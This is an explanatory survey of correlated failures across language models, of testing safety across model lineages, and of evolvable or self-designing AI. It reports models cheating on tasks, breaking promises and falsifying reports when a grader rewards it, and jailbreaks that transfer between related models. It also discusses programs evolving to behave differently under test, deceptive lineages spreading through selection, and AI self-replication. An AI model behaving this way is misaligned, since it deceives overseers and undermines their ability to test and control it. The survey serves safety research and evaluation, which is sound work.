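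*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its data and training, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model seek reward strongly enough for this test to detect.

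Desirable traits can spread too. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations in fields including health, education and law, and used them to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It found evidence that a small amount of this training can improve a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

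## Do today's language models fail in the same places?

Language models from different companies fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers call this correlated failure. Part of the overlap exists because some questions are harder than others, and researchers disagree about how much remains after accounting for difficulty.

Many released models share a lineage, and developers train even separate lineages on overlapping data with similar methods. Lineages also mix when developers train one model on another's outputs (distillation). *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, which come from two other companies.

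A monoculture is a population whose members are so alike that one fault affects most of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways in which a system of several AI agents can fail. In this failure, the agents all break down on the same inputs, though the organisation using them may think they check one another.

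### Five models failing at once

If an organisation uses five models that each fail on 10% of inputs, and the failures are independent, all five will fail together on about one input in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

Now suppose that each model still fails on 10% of inputs, but half of those failures have a common cause that affects all five models at once. All five then fail together on about 5% of inputs, which is 5,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each model's failure rate is the same in both cases.

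Comparing models two at a time can miss it too. Here are two sets of four questions, with the models that get each one wrong:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Second set | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. But no question in the first set has all three models wrong, while a quarter of the questions in the second set do.

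Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best estimate of this share from pairwise correlations was 2.3%.

With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Some of those failures may also be faults in the test. If the answer key is wrong, or the automatic grader rejects correct answers because of their format, all the models that solved the problem appear to have failed together.

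Test format also affects how many shared failures are visible. Chen gave the models graduate-level science questions without answer options, and they all failed the same 12.7% of the questions. Multiple choice hides such failures, because if 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would guess wrong is about four in a billion.

### Do models give the same wrong answers?

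Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong options were equally likely |
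|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Shared origins explained some of the agreement. After adjustment for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added about 8 points. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

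They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and simulated a job market. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used language models to choose, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were poor candidates for every job.

Models that get a question wrong can choose the same wrong answer even when another model gets it right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

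Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than chance, and one means they agree completely. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both are right 36% of the time. Both are wrong 16% of the time, and a third of those times they choose the same wrong option, so chance agreement is 41.3%. If they actually agree on 65% of questions, κ is 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

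Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in the résumé ratings and on both leaderboards.

Similarity between models is a problem when one grades another. All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

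### How hard questions create agreement

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that whether agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline researchers choose. Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. The models don't influence each other and share no particular weakness.

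| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each model is wrong | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that both are wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |

Two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, so a researcher who knows only that rate would expect both to be wrong on 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). They are actually both wrong on 25%. The whole excess comes from mixing easy and hard questions, though it could be mistaken for a shared weakness, because the models' errors are independent within each kind of question.

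Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, in which

probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the ability of the language model, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

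However, they had to estimate difficulty from the same models whose agreement they were measuring, which can hide a real monoculture. Ten identical models, for example, would either all get a question right or all get it wrong. The analysis would then classify every question as very easy or very hard and find no excess agreement.

Something similar happened with real models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, the models appeared nearly independent. As they added models from other companies, some questions turned out to be hard only for OpenAI's models, and the excess agreement among those models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent errors, so researchers have to decide in advance what the baseline may explain.

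### What remains after allowing for difficulty

The HELM results are ambiguous. The models may be nearly independent after accounting for difficulty, or they may be too alike for the analysis to detect what they share. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that followed the models' families and contributors, not overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They concluded that some monoculture is real.

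The extra agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture is also a fairly robust finding. All pairs on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so question difficulty alone cannot easily explain why related pairs agree more than unrelated pairs of similar accuracy.

The trend toward more agreement among more capable models is less certain, because strong models mostly fail on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Suppose half of the questions have three equally tempting wrong options, so two independent models that are both wrong pick the same option a third of the time. On the other half, 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, so the models agree 53.5% of the time. Two weak models that miss half of each kind agree on 43% of their shared errors. Two strong models that miss 5% of the first kind and half of the second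 agree on 53%, even though they are just as independent as the weak ones.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain their trend, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This makes difficulty a somewhat less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of tempting wrong answers.

Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids the circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed. Nine models from seven families then labelled the same pairs, and the majority human label counted as correct.

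All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer groups. On items that all nine models got wrong, they wrongly chose "contradiction" about half the time, which suggests a shared bias toward that answer. But disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a language model, so difficulty may explain more of the gap.

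Other shared patterns have trivial causes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a smaller effect remained.

Joint failure is equally harmful to someone relying on several models whether it comes from hard questions or shared training, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. Adding a differently trained model of the same ability may help a great deal if the models share a blind spot, but it will help little if the questions are too hard for current models.

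### Similar answers to open-ended questions

The same dispute has arisen over tasks with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers to text embeddings and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

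Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but the two answers in a pair were usually to different requests. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that these pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which means that much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request.

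Some excess similarity remained. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored that high, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model, rather than embeddings, to label the metaphors. Time was described as a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the answers they obtained from the original study.

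Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Does similar writing predict shared failure?

Two models can choose the same metaphor and still make different mistakes in arithmetic. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similarity in the meaning of models' answers, or in how the text is put together, predicts shared failure on other tasks. They had 38 models answer the same 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks.

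To compare how texts are put together, they used a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The distance between texts x and y is

NCD = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the compressed size. If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 bytes together, the distance is (650 − 400)/500, or 0.5.

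This distance also depends on which characters the texts use and how often. Tieman and Markou therefore randomly shuffled the characters in each text, which changes only their order, and measured the distance again. They then removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects character order, and they treat it as a clue to differences in how the texts were generated.

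Their measure of shared failure was how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one was wrong, with a correction for chance. They compared the pairs closest together on each measure with those farthest apart:

| Measure of difference | Shared failure, closest pairs | Shared failure, farthest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the answers | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| Order of the text | 0.167 | 0.086 |

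Pairs of models whose text differed most in order had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs, while differences in meaning had almost no effect. After adjusting for capability and meaning, the average correlation between difference in order and shared failure was −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clear enough to exclude zero on only four.

A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so it is a weak predictor for any particular pair. The result also depends on removing the effect of the characters used. Without that step, models that looked more different failed together slightly more often. Because the study compared existing models, it doesn't show that choosing more distant models would make a group fail less.

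The correction for chance accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is, but it uses only the models' overall error rates to estimate how often both are wrong. The average level of shared failure may therefore still partly reflect hard questions, as in the example with 50 easy and 50 hard ones. This matters less when comparing pairs, since all pairs were tested on the same benchmarks.

### How many inputs does it take to make a group fail?

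Benchmarks measure failure on ordinary questions, but some people deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers usually test for this by trying to make each model fail separately, or by checking how many models a single input affects. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced a measure that covers the cases in between, called systemic adversarial robustness:

SAR = k / M

M is the number of models in the group, and k is the smallest number of inputs that together make a chosen share of the models fail. The tester must specify which inputs are allowed. A low value means that a few inputs are enough to make that share fail, which indicates a monoculture.

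Suppose that in each of two groups of ten models, every model can be made to fail, and the most effective input makes six fail. The usual tests can't distinguish the groups. In the first group, a second input makes the other four fail, so two inputs cover all ten models and the group's SAR is 2/10, or 0.2. In the second group, each of the other four needs its own input, so the group needs five inputs and its SAR is 5/10, or 0.5.

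In an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, groups that mixed architectures had higher SAR than groups that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then trained 20 varied networks on labels from a single teacher network. SAR fell substantially, although the individual networks were not noticeably easier to fool.

They also tested language models before and after training on a shared teacher's outputs. A model failed if a separate classifier labelled its response harmful. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to make every model in a group fail.

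| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These numbers are estimates that can be too high but not too low, because finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is impractical.

Each comparison uses the same models and requests, so differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain the decline. But the models may have become easier to break individually. In a third group, of ten small models, SAR for 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards whatever the source of the data, so a stronger test would compare models that share a teacher with models that each had a different teacher.

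## What can safety tests of a few members show about a whole population?

Developers with a large population of systems can usually test only a fraction of it. Suppose 1% of the members have a dangerous trait and the test always detects it. If the developers pick members at random, the probability that n independent tests all fail to find the trait is 0.99^n. They need 299 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous member, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

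If 1% of the population has the trait, testing 60 randomly chosen members has only a 45% chance of finding it. If all 60 pass, the developers can be 95% confident that less than about 4.9% of the population has the trait.

Now suppose the 60 members come from six lineages, ten from each, and either every member of a lineage has the trait or none does. All ten tests within a lineage give the same result, so the 60 tests are only as informative as six. The chance of finding the trait drops to about 6%, and six clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 39%. These figures assume that the population has many more than six lineages. If it has exactly six, testing one member of each shows which members of the population have the trait.

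Most lineages are neither perfectly uniform nor as varied as the whole population. Survey statisticians handle such cases with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (b − 1)r)

Here n is the number of tested members and b is the number tested from each lineage. The correlation r is zero if two members of a lineage are no more alike in the trait than two random members of the population, and one if they are always the same. Kohli's conversion of nine judges into 2.18 votes is the special case in which all members form one group.

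| r | 60 tests, ten from each of six lineages | 60 tests, two from each of 30 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 |

Spreading the tests over more lineages improves precision whenever relatives are alike, and doesn't reduce it when they aren't. The formula describes the precision of an estimated average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding a rare trait when r is between zero and one.

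A single attempt may also give the wrong result for a member, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that asking once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of one, decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 19.4%. Even at zero, the most predictable setting, the rate was 7.8%. Repeating the test on the same model reduces this error but provides no information about other models.

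### How much relatives have in common

To use the formula, a tester needs an estimate of r. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for one. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The researchers used 75 small base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Models trained on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

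Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. They compared these rates, prompt by prompt, for every pair of models. The last column of the table shows what share of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time were also prompts that the other model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time.

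| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Training on the same data in separate runs raised the correlation only slightly. Even repeating a run with the same seed raised it only to 0.844, because parallel calculations on graphics chips can produce slightly different results each time. A developer who retrains a model from an identical recipe therefore can't assume the old test results still apply.

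The correlations in the table compare patterns over prompts, so they are not values of r. But Chang and colleagues also divided up the variation in the models' overall failure rates. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of it, the particular run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Two models built on the same run share the first two sources, so r is about 0.81 for this trait. Sixty models from six runs would then count as about seven independent models. If relatives share only their pretraining data, r is 0.49 and the 60 count as about 11.

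These estimates are rough, since the share due to data could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. In practice, models built on one base differ in more than the order of their training examples, which probably lowers r. The largest models had only a billion parameters. The automatic judge missed many refusals, and the average failure rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same run were more alike.

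Variation between runs can mislead even comparisons of overall rates. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model from each, the result contradicted the ranking based on all the models 23.4% of the time. With one model per dataset, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical differences between datasets. Using three base models per dataset reduced it to 1.99 points.

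Later training adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another.

A difference between training methods can be clear despite differences between seeds. *DACE* (2026) compares two ways of training a model against an attacking model, with three runs of each. On one set of attacks, the two methods' average success rates differed by 12.83 percentage points, while the standard deviations between runs of the same method were 1.55 and 0.70. Only one seven-billion-parameter model was tested with repeated runs, and most of the other results came from single runs.

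Cost is a common reason for not repeating the training. *SHARD* (2026) tested a safety method on seven models, but retraining them all from several seeds was beyond its budget. It instead generated new answers from two of the trained models, five times per prompt. This measures how much one model's answers vary, but a second training run might still produce a safer or less safe model.

### Differences between models and stages of training

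Models from different developers can differ far more than models that differ only in their seeds. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

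Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that cheating was rare. A model's developer also doesn't reliably predict its results across tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, from Nvidia.

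The number of scenarios limits the precision of the cheating rates. Repeated runs of one scenario are likely to have the same result, much as members of a lineage behave alike. If the results nearly always match, thousands of runs provide little more information than 25 independent tests. This matters little for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but a gap of a few points could depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose.

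The UK's AI Security Institute found a much narrower range in tests of hacking skill, where it counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Even if the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that the models' cheating rates were unrelated to their capability, so a tester can't assume that a newer model cheats more or less than its predecessor.

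A single model can also change substantially during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) saw this when they tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3 from a run without safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it made the coding task easier.

Some copies of each version had learned, from invented documents, that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Other copies had learned the reverse.

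| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the test had covered only copies that expected a reward for honesty, the late version would have looked safer than the early one. But when the late version held the opposite belief, it broke more than twice as many promises. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports. On tests of coding style, the grader's influence clearly grew during training on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

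Testing members from different lineages can still give misleading results if every test leads the models to expect a reward for good behaviour. Testers therefore need to vary the test conditions as well as the models.

### Widening the set of tests

A search for test prompts can lose diversity if it keeps only the prompts that most often make a model misbehave, because variations on one successful prompt may soon fill the collection. Rainbow Teaming, a method published in 2024, avoids this by using MAP-Elites. It sorts prompts into a grid by features such as the kind of harm and the style of the request, and keeps the most effective prompt in each cell. Later methods have changed how the search writes new prompts and how it defines the cells.

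Suppose a tester distinguishes ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request, which makes 100 cells. An ordinary search might return 500 effective prompts that all belong to three cells, and so cover 3% of them. A quality-diversity search that returned 90 prompts, each in a different cell, would cover 90%. The second collection is smaller, but much more likely to include a kind of failure that the developers have not yet fixed.

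As with any MAP-Elites grid, full coverage can still miss things, for example a dangerous behaviour that fits none of the ten kinds of harm. The share of prompts in the collection that cause a failure is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search selected those prompts for causing failures. For the same reason, the calculation that led to 299 tests doesn't apply to these prompts.

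A collection of attacks built against one model may also miss the weaknesses of related models. Chang and colleagues compared 91 general attack patterns. The same pattern worked best against two models 67% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, but only 27% of the time if they shared just their pretraining data. It would therefore make sense to repeat the search on at least one member of each lineage, then run the combined collection on every member.

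### When the test decides who is copied

In a population that keeps evolving, developers copy the members that pass a safety test and discard those that fail, so the test adds its own selection pressure.

Suppose 1% of members behave safely only when tested, and always pass. The other 99% are safe but fail by mistake 10% of the time. After each round, the developers discard the failures and refill the population with copies of the members that passed. The ratio of unsafe to safe members then grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each round. After 44 rounds, half of the population is unsafe, and after 88 rounds, 99% is. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises from 90% to nearly 100%, so the population appears to the developers to be getting safer.

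Diversity helps a search escape poor solutions, but it also makes a population more likely to contain a variant that passes a safety test without being safe, which selection can then spread. If one in 1,000 new variants is like this, a population of ten different variants has about a 1% chance of including one, and a population of 1,000 different variants has about a 63% chance.

In experiments with self-copying programs in Avida, an experimenter wanted to prevent mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that were faster than their parents. Eventually, programs evolved that copied themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly everywhere else. They could do this because the test supplied different inputs from the ordinary environment. Any mutation that linked slow copying to the test's inputs helped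 its carriers survive, so this behavior could evolve without the programs having any concept of a test.

Making the test resemble ordinary conditions removes such cues, though removing them all is difficult. Developers can also set aside some tests and never use their results to decide which members to copy. A widening gap between these results and those of the tests used for selection would be a warning. But if developers discard every member that fails the separate tests, those tests also become part of selection, and the warning loses its value.

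### The debate over evolvable AI

How serious this problem becomes may depend on how much control people keep over copying. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels (PNAS, April 2026), discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control.

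According to the abstract, selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasitism evolved in Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs, although nobody had designed a fitness score that rewarded it. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied themselves faster evolved first, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce. Programs that exploited the parasites, and others that were immune to them, evolved later.

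AI systems might also evolve faster than organisms do. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might work out the code it needs in order to spread, then find and adopt it, without waiting for a useful mutation to occur by chance. According to the article, however, current trends probably don't yet amount to one of evolution's major transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life.

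The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that the danger is further off than the paper suggests, since today's AI systems are domesticated. He had argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that whether evolution makes AI selfish or dangerous depends on which traits people select for and who controls reproduction. Dogs evolved under human selection too, and breeders mostly got the animals they wanted.

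*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because as AI systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by their phenotypes, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. The sampling calculation supports this point, since testers need about three million independent tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million uses. No number of tests will find a failure that never occurs under test conditions.

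In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testers will probably have to rely on behaviour and that this carries some risk, but he points out that breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for software, because a developer may run millions of copies of a model that all have the same fault, while a dog with a rare dangerous trait is only one animal.

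The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says that a deceiver in biology gains something for its own survival or reproduction, but the future of a deployed language model doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He therefore thinks such models only appear to deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that deceptive abilities, whatever their origin, can give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain new abilities, including replication.

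Deception can spread without the kind of self-interest Boudry has in mind, even if the model has no goal of its own. If users or graders rate misleading answers more highly, training makes such answers more common, in the same way that following hints spread in the experiments of Soubki and colleagues. Developers may then choose the resulting model as the base for the next one.

Another disagreement is over how much proof regulators should wait for. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities could allow an ecosystem to develop.

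Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm, because it overlooks what people lose by doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. Still, both sides want to prevent the release of self-replicating AI agents into the open. They disagree mainly about how close that danger is and how safe breeding would be in the meantime.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

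Neither scenario fully describes a system in which AIs design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, analyses this case. The model arranges all possible programs in a tree that branches from one original program, with each program connected to the successors it might design. The population changes according to

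yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, and fₘ is its fitness, meaning how much computing power people allocate to its descendants. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. People control f but not Q.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. The exponent can differ greatly from the program's own fitness. For example, program A could have a fitness of three while all its descendants have a fitness of one, and program B could have a fitness of one while all its descendants have a fitness of two.

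| Generation | A and its descendants | B and its descendants | Share descended from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 84% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99% |

Developers who tested only the first generation would have judged A the better program, yet almost all of the later population descends from B. Similarly, if B is harmless but tends to design dangerous successors, a safety test of B alone will not reveal the problem. Developers would have to test new generations as they appear, including the successors of programs that passed.

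Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program can design only a worse successor, the population gets worse each generation, whatever people select for. But Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing what he calls a locked copy of itself.

High fitness is not necessarily good for people, though. Suppose a program's fitness is its usefulness plus the extra credit it gains by deceiving its evaluators. One program has a usefulness of 5 and gains nothing by deception, so its fitness is 5. Another has a usefulness of 4 and gains 2 by deception, so its fitness is 6. If the two start in equal numbers and each designs successors like itself, the deceptive lineage makes up 86% of the population after ten generations, and average usefulness falls from 4.5 to about 4.1.

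Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs could then no longer reproduce by misleading human judges, but they could still exploit flaws in an automatic score. The cheating rates from Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute show that current models often do this. An objective score therefore helps only if a program has to do the task to score well.

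The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustments they make to their designs in response to how people behave. Both could make selection harder to control.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to determine when a system has become capable of evolving. They propose checking for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances of itself
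- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- it can vary them, for example by rewriting or merging
- rewards, benchmarks, the market or other pressures favour some versions over others
- it has access to an environment such as the web or cloud computers

Release would then depend on fixed limits, such as a ban on acquiring cloud computing power without human involvement. Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, added weights and model mergers. Testers could use these records to choose members from different lineages and to estimate how many independent tests they have done. But the proposed list does not mention training data written by other models, which can also pass on traits. Two models with entirely separate records may therefore still be closely related.

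## Does diversity make a group of AI systems more robust?

Developers could use lineage records to assemble a group of systems with different origins. Whether such a group would be more robust depends on what "robust" means. People use the word for three separate claims: a varied group may adapt better when conditions change, its combined answer may be more accurate, and its members may be less likely to fail together.

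### Adapting when conditions change

Diversity helps a population adapt to new conditions if some members already suit them. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (Hughes, 2016), a student dissertation, compared a basic evolutionary algorithm with six designed to preserve diversity. Each had a population of 50 strings of 100 bits. A string's score was the height of a peak (a target string) minus the number of bits in which the two differed, using whichever peak gave the higher result.

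One test had a single peak of height 100. After 150 and 300 generations, each of the peak's bits flipped with probability 0.1, changing about ten bits each time. Another test had two fixed peaks, all zeros and all ones, both starting at height 100. After 150 generations the all-zeros peak fell to 80, and after 300 it rose back to 100 while the all-ones peak fell to 80.

The middle columns give the best score since the last change, averaged over the whole run.

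| Method | One moving peak | Two peaks that switch | Best score after the second switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 95.4 | 89.8 | 87 |
| Ban on duplicates | 95.6 | 89.9 | 87 |
| Islands | 92.9 | 87.6 | 87 |
| Deterministic crowding | 91.6 | 89.8 | 98 |
| Fitness sharing | 93.1 | 90.5 | 94 |
| Clearing | 93.6 | 92.1 | 99 |

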